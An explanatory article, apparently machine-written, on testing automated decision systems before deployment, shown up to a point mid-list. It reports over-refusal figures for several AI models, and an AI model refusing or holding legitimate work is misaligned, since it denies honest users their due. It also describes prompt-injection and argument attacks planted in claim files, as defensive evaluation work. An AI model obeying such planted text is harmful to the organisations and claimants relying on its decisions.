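# Test sets that measure accuracy and adversarial robustness before a decision is automated

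## Automated decisions and the two kinds of test case

Insurers, banks, employers and online platforms handle large numbers of similar cases, and many now let software decide some of them without a person. A decision system is software that receives a case and returns an outcome from a fixed set, such as approve, refuse or refer to a person. Before an organisation automates decisions with such a system, it normally runs the system on past cases whose right outcome it knows and counts how often the system gets them right. That count is a fair guide to how the system will handle ordinary cases, but cases written to fool the system need a separate test because the count predicts those poorly.

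### Three kinds of decision system

The most familiar kind of automated decision-maker is a scoring model on tabular data. Each case is a row, with columns such as the amount of the claim, the age of the policy and the number of earlier claims. The developer fits the model to past rows with known outcomes, and the model then gives each new row a number, such as an estimated probability of fraud. The insurer uses a cut-off to decide what happens next, and might pay every claim below 10% and send the rest to a person. The model can't use information that has no column. *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, a post by the email security company Abnormal, gives an example. Whether a vendor would really change its bank details in the middle of an invoice thread depends on the text and on how businesses behave, but a model on hand-made features has only the signals its designers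 chose. The fixed columns also limit an attacker, who can change only the ones that applicants fill in.

A language model can take the whole file: the claim form, the repair invoice and the claimant's letter, along with the insurer's written instructions. It generates an answer as text, and the surrounding software extracts the outcome from it. Such a system can weigh information that nobody made a column for. But the insurer's instructions and the claimant's letter both reach the model as text through the same channel, so the letter can influence how the model handles the rest of the file.

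A typed decision model is a language model that returns a probability, an option or a score instead of text. Tang and Zheng (2026) explain in *Typed Decision Models* that the calling software sends a "state", which is the material to judge, and one or more questions, each with a finite list of permitted answers. The model returns a probability for every answer. The caller can write new categories with each request, whereas an ordinary classifier's developer fixes them during training. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers from the first days of this literature and found no accuracy advantage in the typed output itself over older ways of reading probabilities from a language model. The clearest gains were in speed and cost, which give firms enough reason to automate decisions that they would not have automated before.

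The best-known model of this kind is Jev, from the San Francisco company TypeSafe. TypeSafe released it in early access on 15 September 2026 and, according to The Indian Express' *Meet Jev, the new AI model built to make decisions*, opened it to everyone six days later. TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, sums it up as "unstructured state in, typed probabilistic decisions out". Jev answers three main types of question:

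- *Choice* picks from named options. In an example from *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a customer writes that an app crashes on startup, and the question is which team should handle the ticket. Jev returns "technical", with probabilities of 0.03 for billing, 0.95 for technical and 0.02 for delivery.
- *Noul*, TypeSafe's name for a yes/no question, returns the probability of "yes".
- *Score* rates the input against ordered levels. Snowflake, a data company whose own decision model offers the same three types, illustrates this with a customer's frustration: calm, frustrated but civil, or very angry.

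For Choice and Score, Jev adds a confidence value between 0 and 1. This value summarises how concentrated the probabilities are (AI Engineer, *Jev CEO*, 2026). It is therefore high whenever the model puts nearly all the probability on one answer, even if that answer is wrong. Jev does not provide a written explanation with it. In an example from Kumari's *What is Jev?* (2026), software must mark a complaint as urgent, normal or low priority. The software receives the label and the probabilities, but no reason that a supervisor could read.

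Microsoft followed in October 2026 with Microsoft-Decision-1. Given a situation, a question and a fixed set of options, it returns a probability for each option. It handles yes/no questions, multiple choice, ratings and the grading of other models' output against a rubric. Smith (2026) reports in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* that Microsoft made it by further training Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, and that independent validation of Microsoft's accuracy claims is still limited. Microsoft advises developers to check the model and their confidence thresholds on examples representative of the intended use, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (2026).

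Services mostly use thresholds to turn a probability into a decision. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on typed decision models, describes a banking application that approves a transfer when confidence exceeds 0.9 and defers when it is below 0.5. For a yes/no question, a service may send every probability between 0.3 and 0.7 to a reviewer and treat the rest as a plain yes or no. Some services involve no reviewer. Agentgateway, an open-source proxy between users and language models, can have Jev rate each request for danger on a scale from 0 to 3, and it rejects any request rated 2 or more.

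The model is often only part of the decision system. In a refund example that AI Engineer reports from TypeSafe, Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code then checks eligibility and applies the refund limit. The wording of the customer's message can change Jev's estimate, but it cannot change how the code compares two numbers, provided the numbers come from the company's own records. A test of the model alone may therefore overstate or understate what an attacker can achieve against the whole system.

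Almeida's claim that Jev "can't" hallucinate, since it generates no free text, is about the form of the output. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) points out that the software constructs the output in a way that rules out format errors, so their absence is no evidence that the decisions are good. "Approve" is a correctly formatted answer even when the insurer should refuse the claim. TypeSafe also trains Jev for calibration, which means that answers with a stated probability of 80% should be correct about 80% of the time. Calibration is more useful, but it is an average over a set of cases, and that set changes once people start to tailor what they write to the system.

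### When the applicant writes part of the input

Jack & Jill, a recruitment marketplace, uses Jev to score 6,000 candidates for each open role and passes the top 2,000 to a second model, according to AI Engineer. Before it switched to Jev from a Google model, the company ran both on the same candidates for 150 roles. Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, against 93.9% for the other model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test was sensible and used real outcomes. But future candidates may have a reason to write for Jev in particular, which these candidates did not have because Jack & Jill had not yet adopted it.

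Suppose that a certain phrase makes a system approve claims it should refuse, and that one in 10,000 past claimants happened to use it. A test on 2,000 past claims then has about an 82% chance of containing no claim with that phrase (0.9999 to the power of 2,000). If the test does contain one, the error lowers measured accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, which is too little to notice. After automation, the phrase's frequency depends on how many claimants find out that it works rather than on chance, and the system will respond in much the same way each time the phrase is used.

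More past cases would not solve this. Accuracy on past cases is an average over the ways people wrote when a person was usually going to read the file, whereas an attacker looks for the unusual inputs that the system gets wrong. Two systems that are each wrong on 5% of past cases can differ greatly in how much someone must change in a typical case to cause an error, and the 5% figure doesn't measure that difference.

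In the basic situation Hu and colleagues describe, the attacker writes part of the material that the model judges, such as a support ticket, a post under moderation, or a note accompanying an insurance claim. They assume that the attacker can also query the same public model repeatedly and see its probabilities. A fraudster may want a wrong approval, while another attacker may want only to lower the model's confidence in correct answers so that cases pile up with the human reviewers. In their experiments, Jev's accuracy fell from 92.9% on unaltered questions to 53.8% under attack, which suggests that the gap between the two kinds of accuracy can be very wide.

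That figure comes from a deliberately strong attack on one version of one model. Most claimants do not attack the system, so an insurer should not expect half of its claims to go wrong. The figure does show that a system can answer more than nine questions in ten correctly and still fail easily when attacked.

### From spam filters to decisions by language models

Computer scientists described this problem long before anyone used a language model to decide a claim. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi and colleagues (2004) noted that ordinary machine learning assumes the process that generates the data is independent of the classifier. This assumption fails in spam filtering, intrusion detection and fraud detection, because the people who produce the data alter it to get past the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues modeled this as a game between two players. The spammer gains when a message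 gets through but loses something with each change to it, while the filter's owner gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones. They worked out the spammer's best changes against a simple statistical filter, then designed a filter that anticipates those changes. In their experiments on spam, the second filter did much better than one trained in the standard way.

In that set-up, the altered message is still spam, so the filter's correct answer stays the same while its input changes. Present-day tests share this feature. Later researchers applied the idea to other text classifiers by adding distracting sentences or replacing words with synonyms. Language models then made prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places an instruction inside material that the model was only supposed to judge. An argument or a stranger's opinion can also change the model's decision without giving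 it an instruction.

Hu and colleagues observe that the usual attack benchmarks for language models cannot measure the errors that attacks cause in typed decision models. Those benchmarks test for harmful text or for an action that the attacker requested. A typed decision model writes no text, and its wrong answers have the same form as its right ones, so the tester must know the right answer to each case in advance. *JevAdvBench* consists of 862 unaltered questions with reference answers and 5,586 altered versions for which a review confirmed that the reference answers still hold.

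### The basic terms, and an insurer with two systems to choose from

In a hypothetical example, an insurer wants to automate decisions on repair claims of up to £2,000. It has two candidate systems, A and B, and two sets of test cases.

The clean set contains test cases that nobody altered to fool the system, and most of them usually come from past cases. The insurer's clean set has 2,000 past claims. Each claim has an expected outcome, the outcome or range of outcomes that counts as correct. Clean accuracy is the share of clean cases that the system decides correctly. System A decides 1,900 of the 2,000 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 95%. System B decides 1,860 correctly, or 93%.

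With a typed decision model, the tester also has to define when a probability counts as correct. Hu and colleagues count a yes/no answer as correct if the probability is on the right side of one half, and a Choice answer if the most probable option is the expected one. For a Score question, they average the levels, weighted by their probabilities, and count the answer as correct if the average is within half a level of the expected answer. If a model gives 10% to "calm" (level 0), 60% to "frustrated but civil" (level 1) and 30% to "very angry" (level 2), the average is 1.2, which is correct if the expected level is 1.

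The hostile set contains test cases that someone wrote or altered to make the system decide wrongly, again with an expected outcome for each. The insurer's hostile set has 400 claims, each in an unaltered version, called the base case, and an attacked version. One base case might be a claim for a worn-out boiler under a policy that excludes wear and tear, so the expected outcome is to refuse. The attacked version might add a remark that a neighbour thinks the insurer ought to pay. The policy still excludes the damage, so the expected outcome is still to refuse, which makes the alteration outcome-preserving. The testers used 40 attack techniques, or distinct ways of fooling a system, each on ten claims.

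A flip is a change from a correct decision on the base case to a wrong one on the attacked version. Not every change of decision is a flip, because a change can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. A system that gives the same wrong answer every time never changes its decision. Microsoft, for example, reports an average decision-change probability of 1.3% for Microsoft-Decision-1 across eight ways of varying the input. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft’s Decision-1 AI Model Claims 35x Faster Speed Than GPT-6 Sol* notes that this company figure still needs independent validation.

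System A decides 380 of the 400 base cases correctly and flips on 38 of those. System B decides 372 correctly and flips on 12. The attack success rate is the number of flips divided by the number of base cases the system decided correctly, which is 38/380, or 10%, for A and 12/372, or about 3.2%, for B. Accuracy under attack is the share of all hostile cases that the system decides correctly, where a case it already got wrong before the attack counts as wrong. This is 380 − 38 = 342 out of 400, or 85.5%, for A and 372 − 12 = 360 out of 400, or 90%, for B.

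| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on past claims (of 2,000) | 1,900 | 1,860 |
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Correct on base cases (of 400) | 380 | 372 |
| Flips | 38 | 12 |
| Attack success rate | 10% | 3.2% |
| Accuracy under attack | 85.5% | 90% |

The attack success rate and accuracy under attack have different denominators. An attack can succeed only on a case that the system would otherwise decide correctly, so the attack success rate excludes the 20 base cases that A got wrong without an attack and the 28 that B got wrong. Accuracy under attack includes them. With these definitions, accuracy under attack equals accuracy on the base cases multiplied by one minus the attack success rate (for A, 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855). Other definitions of both scores are in use and can give different numbers for the same results.

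A leads by two percentage points on the clean set, and B leads by four and a half on the hostile set. An insurer that tested only on past claims would choose A and would not see that it does worse on hostile ones. An insurer with both sets of results can base its choice on how many of the incoming claims are hostile and what each kind of error costs.

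## Building the clean set from past cases

A test on the insurer's 2,000 archived claims would probably mislead. Staff kept the archive to settle claims rather than to test decisions. Some of its fields reveal the answer, some of the recorded decisions were wrong, and some frauds were paid as ordinary claims because nobody noticed them.

### From the archive to a sample

The insurer first has to define the decision, because "handle repair claims" is too loose to test. The definition has to state which claims the system will receive, when it will decide, what material it will have then and which outcomes it may return. If the system decides as soon as the claimant submits the form and the invoice, the test must leave out an engineer's report that arrives a week later.

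Recent claims make a better test set because policy wording, prices and claimants' habits change. A full year is better than a quarter if claims vary by season, with burst pipes in winter and storm damage in autumn. But when the right answer depends on later events, the cases must be old enough for those events to have happened. A three-year loan with no missed payments after two months could still default, so a lender often has to test on older cases than it would like.

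The insurer then draws claims at random from everything it received in that period, including claims that were refused, withdrawn or sent to a specialist. Paid claims alone would be easier to collect, but also easier for the system to get right. If another filter will remove some claims before they reach the system, the sample should come from the claims that pass it.

The next step is to remove duplicates. A claimant who resubmits a form because an attachment was missing leaves two records of one claim. If one record ends up in the development data and the other in the test, the system may have already seen the answer. If both end up in the test, one error counts twice. Claims from the same household or incident cause a milder form of this problem, and the developers should keep each group of related claims on one side of the split. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt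 injection detectors, does the same with texts that derive from a common seed. Separate claims that merely resemble each other should stay, because a common kind of claim should make up the same share of the test as it does of incoming claims.

The test cases should come from later months than the training cases. Google Cloud's *Evaluate a model*, a guide to its anti-money-laundering product, tells users to test on at least the three most recent complete months and to avoid any overlap with the training months. For example, with an end date of 15 April 2023 and five test months, the test covers November 2022 to March 2023, and the training data must stop before November. A random split could train a model on March cases and test it on February ones. If one fraud ring sent fifty similar claims over those months, the model would have learned from about half of them before the test, and it won't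 have that advantage with a new ring.

A language model not trained on the insurer's claims still needs the same split, because developers look at past claims when they write the instructions and set the thresholds. The insurer can use the oldest claims for development, later ones for setting thresholds and the latest for a final test. Someone outside the development team should hold the final test claims. If developers adjust the instructions after seeing the results on those claims, the claims become development data and the insurer needs a new test set.

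Published test sets are a poor substitute for an organisation's own past cases. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors, which are small classifiers that screen text before a language model reads it. With thresholds set so that 1% of harmless texts raised an alarm, a detector called PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in one public benchmark, BIPIA, but only 2.1% in another, AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 full inputs from BIPIA. Liu attributes the gap more to the form of the training texts than to memorised attacks, but under either explanation the BIPIA score did not predict performance on AgentDojo. An organisation that buys a system usually can't inspect the training data, but it can test the system on its own unpublished cases or on cases that arose after the model's training ended.

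Developers can also spoil a test even when no data overlaps. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports perfect scores for new detectors on a benchmark whose builders knew what those detectors measure, and it cautions that the scores are not strictly held-out results.

### Fields that reveal the decision

Leakage occurs when a field in a test case records information learned only after the decision. Most developers would notice that a "settlement amount" of zero reveals a refusal, but a leak in the claim category is harder to spot. For example, the claimant ticks "burst pipe", the handler visits and changes it to "wear and tear", and the database keeps only the second value. A model that reads this field appears to recognise wear and tear from the form, but in production it will receive only "burst pipe".

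Free text makes this worse because a language model can read the whole file, and an archived file may include the refusal letter, a handler's note about a phone call or an attachment whose name mentions an appeal. The remedy is to use the timestamps and change log to rebuild each file as it stood when the system would have decided. Where no log exists, it is safest to drop the field.

Developers can also remove one field at a time and see how far accuracy drops. If most of the accuracy depends on a minor field, that field probably leaks the outcome. Developers can then run the system on new claims while staff decide them, without showing staff its output, and compare the results with those on past claims. This will catch leaks that are hidden in the archive.

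These limits apply only to what the system reads. Whoever sets the expected outcome may use later information, and often should.

### What the official decided, what happened and what the rules required

Suppose a handler paid a £900 claim for a boiler last year. The claimant has made no further claims, and nothing about the case has raised suspicion. But the policy excludes wear and tear, and the photographs show that the boiler had worn out. The archive contains a decision (pay), a later history (nothing went wrong) and a rule (refuse). The insurer has to choose which of them determines the correct answer in the test.

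The official's decision is the easiest label to obtain, because every closed case has one. It works where staff judgment defines the right answer, or where the organisation wants only consistency with its staff. A support desk, for example, might accept an experienced dispatcher's choice of team as the right one for a ticket. In other cases, the score measures agreement with staff, including their mistakes. Staff would automatically score 100% on such a test, so a system that improved on their decisions would look worse than they do. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, treats labels that individuals set at their own discretion as having a high risk of bias. It recommends that dataset builders record who decided on the labels and how they produced them. An organisation can reduce the risk by using only decisions that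 were upheld on appeal or that two handlers reached independently.

Later events are suitable for judging decisions that are really predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay. This works only if someone observed the event and it measures what the decision was about. The same health recommendations describe the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care. This proxy makes people who need treatment but can't get it appear healthy, because little is spent on them. Similarly, the lack of a complaint is weak evidence that refusing a claim was right, since many people never complain.

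For most insurance claims, the correct outcome depends on what the rules required. A reviewer reads the claim and the policy wording in force at the time, without seeing the handler's decision, and sets the expected outcome. This takes far more work than copying the handler's decision from a database. The rules also leave room for judgment, so a borderline claim may have more than one correct outcome, such as "refuse" and "refer to a person". Hostile cases need a further review to confirm that altering the claim did not change the correct outcome.

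An insurer will probably need more than one source of expected outcomes. It can use the policy to decide whether a claim was covered and investigators' later findings to decide whether it was fraudulent, as long as the insurer notes where each case's expected outcome came from.

### When a refusal hides the answer

Even careful records of later events have a gap. A lender, for example, learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends the money. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it as a consultant on small loans. When an officer approved a loan that the software would have refused, their judgments could be checked against the repayment record, but no such record existed for loans that the officer refused and the software would have approved.

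Suppose 10,000 people applied and officers refused 3,000 of them. The system would refuse 2,000 of those 3,000 and approve the other 1,000. Nobody knows the right answer for any of the 3,000, so the system's accuracy over all applicants is uncertain by 30 percentage points.

Comparing the system with the officers is somewhat less uncertain. Both would refuse the same 2,000 applicants, so any errors there cancel out. They disagree on the 1,000 whom the officers would refuse and the system would approve. Relative to the officers' error rate, these cases raise the system's by ten points if all 1,000 would have defaulted and lower it by ten if all would have repaid, so the difference between the two rates lies somewhere in a range 20 points wide. D'Amour derives the general formula from work by Ben-Michael and colleagues. With a single set of human decisions to compare against, the width is (1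 + c) × P(officer refuses and system approves), where c is the cost of refusing a good applicant relative to the cost of approving a bad one. Here c is 1 and the probability is 0.1.

Testing only on approved applicants does not fill the gap. Officers approved those people partly on unrecorded impressions, so they may repay more often than refused applicants with identical records. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) makes this point about judges and about borrowers, who decide for themselves whether to accept a loan offer.

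Credit scorers have long used reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. A lender might fit a model to approved applicants and apply it to the refused ones, or give extra weight to approved applicants who resemble refused ones. Both methods assume that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded characteristics repay equally often. Weighting also requires that every kind of applicant had some real chance of approval. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers under assumptions of this kind, but without them it obtains only ranges for some measures.

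The second assumption often fails. If officers refused every applicant with a recent bankruptcy, the lender has no approved cases of that kind to reweight, and a model can only extrapolate to these applicants. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is typical, because the experts who decide which cases have an observed outcome are trying to predict that same outcome. One response is to treat consistent refusals as correct. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes methods that fill in a negative outcome wherever several decision-makers tend to reject the same kind of case. This is reasonable if the officers agree because they share knowledge, but if they share a prejudice, the test set will record their biased refusals as correct.

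A better approach uses the differences in leniency between reviewers. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method for this called contraction and applied it to bail, where the court learns whether a defendant absconds only if the judge releases them. In lending, suppose a lenient officer approves 900 of 1,000 applicants, while a strict officer approves 700 of another 1,000, and 49 of those 700 default. The tester has the system rank the lenient officer's 900 borrowers by risk and drops the riskiest 200. The outcomes of the remaining 700 are all known because the lenient officer lent to them. If 35 of them defaulted, the system's failure rate is 3.5% of all applicants, compared with 4.9% for the strict officer at the same approval rate.

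This works only if applications reach the officers roughly at random. If the lenient officer gets the easier applicants, the comparison makes the system look better than it is. The method also can't test a system that is more lenient than the most lenient officer, because the outcomes for the 100 applicants she refused are unknown. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) drew on similar differences between New York judges and estimated that an algorithm's release decisions could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed. That figure comes from a simulation on past cases and depends on how well they dealt with the missing outcomes.

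The remedy that requires the fewest assumptions is to approve a small random share of the applicants the lender would otherwise refuse and see whether they repay. The losses may be tolerable for small loans, but few people would accept releasing dangerous defendants at random. Some lenders instead buy data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders, which assumes that people are as likely to repay one loan as another.

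Except in fraud cases, this problem mostly doesn't arise for claims under a written policy, because a reviewer can apply the policy's wording to a refused claim as easily as to a paid one.

### Wrong labels and frauds that nobody found

Even carefully built test sets contain errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt et al., 2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, based on human checks of labels that an algorithm flagged as suspicious. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimates that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam for language models, contain an error. Neither figure comes from a claims archive, where the rate could be lower or much higher.

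At a 3.3% error rate, 66 of the insurer's 2,000 claims would have a wrong expected outcome, and a flawless system would score 96.7%. Systems A and B differ by only 40 claims, fewer than the 66 with wrong labels. If the wrong labels are scattered at random, they lower both scores similarly. They do more harm when they follow a pattern, because a system that has learned the handlers' habits gets credit for repeating their mistakes. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that archive data alone cannot reveal this kind of bias. If handlers refused more claims from one district, the records don't show whether those claims were worse or the handlers were harsher, so experts have to re-examine some of the cases.

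They need to choose those cases with some care, because rechecking only the claims on which System A disagreed with the archive can never lower its score. Suppose reviewers recheck those 100 claims and find that the archive was wrong on 30 of them, which raises A's accuracy from 95% to 96.5%. If they also recheck a random 200 of the 1,900 claims on which A agreed with the archive, they might find that both were wrong on four. That suggests about 38 such errors among the 1,900, which brings A's accuracy down to roughly 94.6%.

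The labeling error that matters most for automation is undetected fraud, which appears in the archive as an honest claim, correctly paid. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) describes the same gap in police records, which show whether a person carried contraband only if officers searched them.

This can make a test score the better system lower. Suppose the 2,000 claims include 40 frauds, of which handlers caught 20 and paid 20. Two further systems, C and D, each make 60 errors on the 1,960 honest claims and refuse all 20 known frauds. C pays all 20 undetected frauds, while D refuses 15 of them.

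| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected frauds refused (of 20) | 0 | 15 |
| Accuracy measured against the archive | 97.0% | 96.25% |
| True accuracy | 96.0% | 96.75% |

D is the better system, but the test ranks it second because every extra fraud it catches counts as an error. The known frauds don't make up for this, since they aren't a fair sample of all frauds. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* describes the general problem, in which the chance that a true case gets recorded depends on the case itself. Whether a sick person sees a doctor, for example, depends on their money and their symptoms. Similarly, an insurer's known frauds are the ones its handlers could notice. Statistical corrections exist, but they require the probability that each kind of fraud comes to light, which the insurer can learn only by looking for frauds its handlers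 missed.

The same caution applies to recall, the share of bad cases that a system finds. Google Cloud's guide measures recall against recorded risk events, and in its sample output a model found 48 of 60 recorded parties, or 80%. If the records left out another 40 bad parties and the model also missed them, its true recall would be 48%.

The direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of paid claims in depth, but this is expensive because fraud is rare. *Threat Domain Partitioning and Sorted Rejection Labeling*, by Yeh, Lee and Pan, describes the method that the identity-checking company Persona uses and puts bad actors at between 0.01% and 1% of cases. At 0.1%, an investigator would have to examine about 1,000 claims to find one fraud. Persona therefore ranks cases by the model's risk score and has people label them from the top, stopping once they have counted as many wrongly rejected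 customers as the company will accept. This measures wrong refusals cheaply, but it won't find the frauds that the model rates as safe. To find those, the insurer needs a small random sample, together with claims flagged by another source, such as a second system or an experienced investigator.

If an earlier system screened past claims, some of them may also contain attacks on software. A hidden instruction to a model belongs in the hostile set, but a forged receipt meant to deceive a handler belongs in the clean set, with "refuse" as its expected outcome. The clean set also needs some harmless text that looks like an instruction.

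### Rare groups and honest look-alikes

A random sample of 2,000 claims will contain about 20 from a group that makes up 1% of claimants, such as people who write through an interpreter. With so few claims, one error changes the group's measured accuracy by five percentage points. The insurer can sample extra claims from the group and then give them less weight when calculating overall accuracy. Suppose the set has 1,800 ordinary claims, decided with 96% accuracy, and 200 from the rare group, decided with 80% accuracy. The unweighted average is 94.4%, but weighting the group at its true 1% share gives an overall accuracy of 95.8%. The insurer should report both the overall 95.8% and the group's 80%.

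Honest look-alikes, which are legitimate cases that resemble attacks, need the same treatment because they are rare in most archives. A claimant might quote the plumber's note, "ignore the first invoice and approve the second", because it explains why there are two invoices. A system that treats such phrases as signs of an attack will refuse the claim or send it to a person. According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), detectors tested only on attacks and ordinary text can look strong while they block realistic harmless messages.

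Researchers have built several public sets of look-alikes, most of them for chat assistants. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe questions written by hand, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses violent words about harmless targets, such as killing a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The set also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, made with minimal edits to the safe questions, such as changing the target to a person. Without the unsafe questions, a model could get a perfect score by answering everything.

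Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench with language models instead of writing the prompts by hand. One model rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound harmful, and other models checked that the results were safe. Its hard subset keeps the prompts that several leading models of 2024 refused. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran both sets on six newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each model refused.

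| Model | XSTest (250 prompts) | OR-Bench-Hard (1,319 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% |

These models now score about the same on XSTest but still differ on OR-Bench-Hard. The Opus 5 figures exclude prompts that Anthropic's own filter blocked, another 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard. The user gets no answer whether the filter or the model refuses, so a test should cover the whole decision system, including its filters.

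NotInject concerns prompt injection, which makes it more relevant to a claims system. To build it, Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary requests to find words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". A language model and three human reviewers then filtered the list to 113 trigger words. A language model wrote 339 harmless sentences using these words, and people checked the results. A third of the sentences contain one trigger word, a third contain two, and a third contain three. None of the four open-source detectors that Li and Liu tested reached 60% accuracy on these sentences, where guessing would give 50%.

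False alarm rates vary widely among newer systems. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report no false alarms for their own model, LLaDA-Guard, while three established safety filters raised more as the number of trigger words increased. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, adding one detector raised false alarms from 3 to 13 of the 339 sentences. That is still only 3.8%, but it shows that a measure against attacks can increase errors on honest text.

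A detector that scores well on NotInject may still raise false alarms on real look-alikes, which aren't built around a word list. Li and Liu trained a detector, InjecGuard, to avoid overreacting to trigger words, and it beat the best earlier detector. Liu later found that InjecGuard gave the same scores as PIGuard on every text he tried. PIGuard raised false alarms on 29.5% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, including a message confirming a password change. Similarly, Shire and Kim found that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on its own held-out data still blocked about a third of the harmless security-related texts they had collected from public sources. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were justified. Training on more look-alikes nearly eliminated the false alarms on specially written examples, but many remained on the collected texts.

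False-alarm rates also vary with the type of document. Liu measured a rate of at most 0.6% for Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on harmless tool outputs. *LongPIBench* (2026) reports rates of 41% on harmless CVs and 95% on harmless emails for a detector of the same name. The two studies may have used different versions or settings, but an employer who relied on the first figure could block two in five applicants. *CAPTURE* (2025) addresses this variation by writing its look-alikes to fit a particular software application, though it still uses NotInject's trigger words.

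How often a model flags harmless requests also depends on how an organisation uses it. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as screeners on the 100 harmless look-alike requests in JailbreakBench, another public set. Jev flagged 27% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 17%, GPT-6 Astra 15% and three GLM models between 9% and 12%. With only 100 requests, Jev's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 36%. When Jordan gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same requests to answer directly, it refused 5%. As a screener, it had followed a strict policy that counted "send to review" as a flag, which probably explains much of the difference. Jev flagged none of 100 legitimate emails, so its 27% rate is specific to one task and one set of thresholds.

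The closest public set to office decisions may be *SteerBench-Work* (2026), which tests whether software at work correctly chooses to proceed or hold. Across the models tested, systems held in 28.1% of cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in 1.0% of cases where they should have held. The set leans towards cases designed to provoke needless caution, so an office shouldn't expect a 28.1% rate in its own traffic. For an insurer, each mistaken hold delays or denies an honest claimant's payment.

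The insurer will get the most relevant look-alikes from its own files. It can search for claims that quote instructions, mention software or repeat someone else's opinion about the payout, and have a reviewer confirm that each claim is honest. If there are too few, staff can write more by changing real claims. These cases belong in the clean set with their normal expected outcome, but the insurer should report accuracy on them separately and weight them in the overall figure by their real share of incoming claims. At full weight, 100 look-alikes in a test of 2,000 claims would count for 5% of the overall figure, probably far more than their real share.

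## Choosing what the hostile cases contain

The insurer's hostile set has 400 claims built with 40 attack techniques. To choose those techniques, the insurer needs a threat model, a description of who might attack the system and what they can do. Without one, testers tend to write the attacks they have read about, and claimants may try different ones.

### Who would attack, and with what

A threat model for a decision system has to specify who gains from a wrong decision, which fields they can write to, how much of the system's answer they see, how often they can try, and what they must spend or risk on each attempt.

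The owner of the worn-out boiler gains if the insurer pays her. She writes the description on the form and the covering letter, ticks the cause of the damage, enters the date and the amount, and chooses the photographs. She can't change the policy record or her claims history. In response, she sees only a payment or a refusal letter. A second claim for the same boiler would look odd, so she probably gets one or two attempts.

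A repair firm is more dangerous. It submits invoices for many different claims and learns which ones the insurer paid. A firm that sends 200 invoices a year can try a new phrase every month and keep those that seem to work. A claims agent who fills in forms for a commission has the same advantage and also writes the descriptions. If the insurer's system runs on a public model, either could also test practice claims on that model, as Hu and colleagues assume, though they would have to guess the insurer's question and thresholds.

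The cost of an attempt affects which techniques turn up in practice. Suppose the boiler claim is for £900. A sentence about a neighbour's opinion takes a minute to write, so it is worth adding even if it works only one time in a hundred, which gives an expected gain of £9. A forged invoice might cost £40 and carry a 5% chance of a fraud investigation that the claimant would pay £2,000 to avoid. Its expected cost is therefore £140, so the forgery is worthwhile only if it works more than about 16% of the time.

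Researchers assume very different attackers. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a job applicant who fully controls a PDF and knows that employers screen by software, but can neither see nor query the system. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, assumes someone who knows how the defence works, queries the system repeatedly and watches what it does each time. The boiler owner is close to the job applicant, while the repair firm is somewhere between the two studies' attackers. The insurer needs cases for both the owner and the firm and should report the results separately, because a system that withstands the boiler owner may still fail against the repair firm.

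### Five families of alteration

It helps to group techniques by what they change in the case:

- *Wording.* The facts stay the same but the words differ. "The boiler had corroded through" becomes "corrosion had opened a hole in the boiler".
- *Added argument or opinion.* The claimant adds material that has no bearing on the policy, such as the neighbour's view or a remark that other insurers would pay.
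- *Planted instructions.* Part of the file addresses the software and tells it what to decide. The text may be in plain view or hidden from human readers.
- *Order or form of the options.* "Approve" moves from last place to first, or the question becomes whether to refuse instead of whether to approve.
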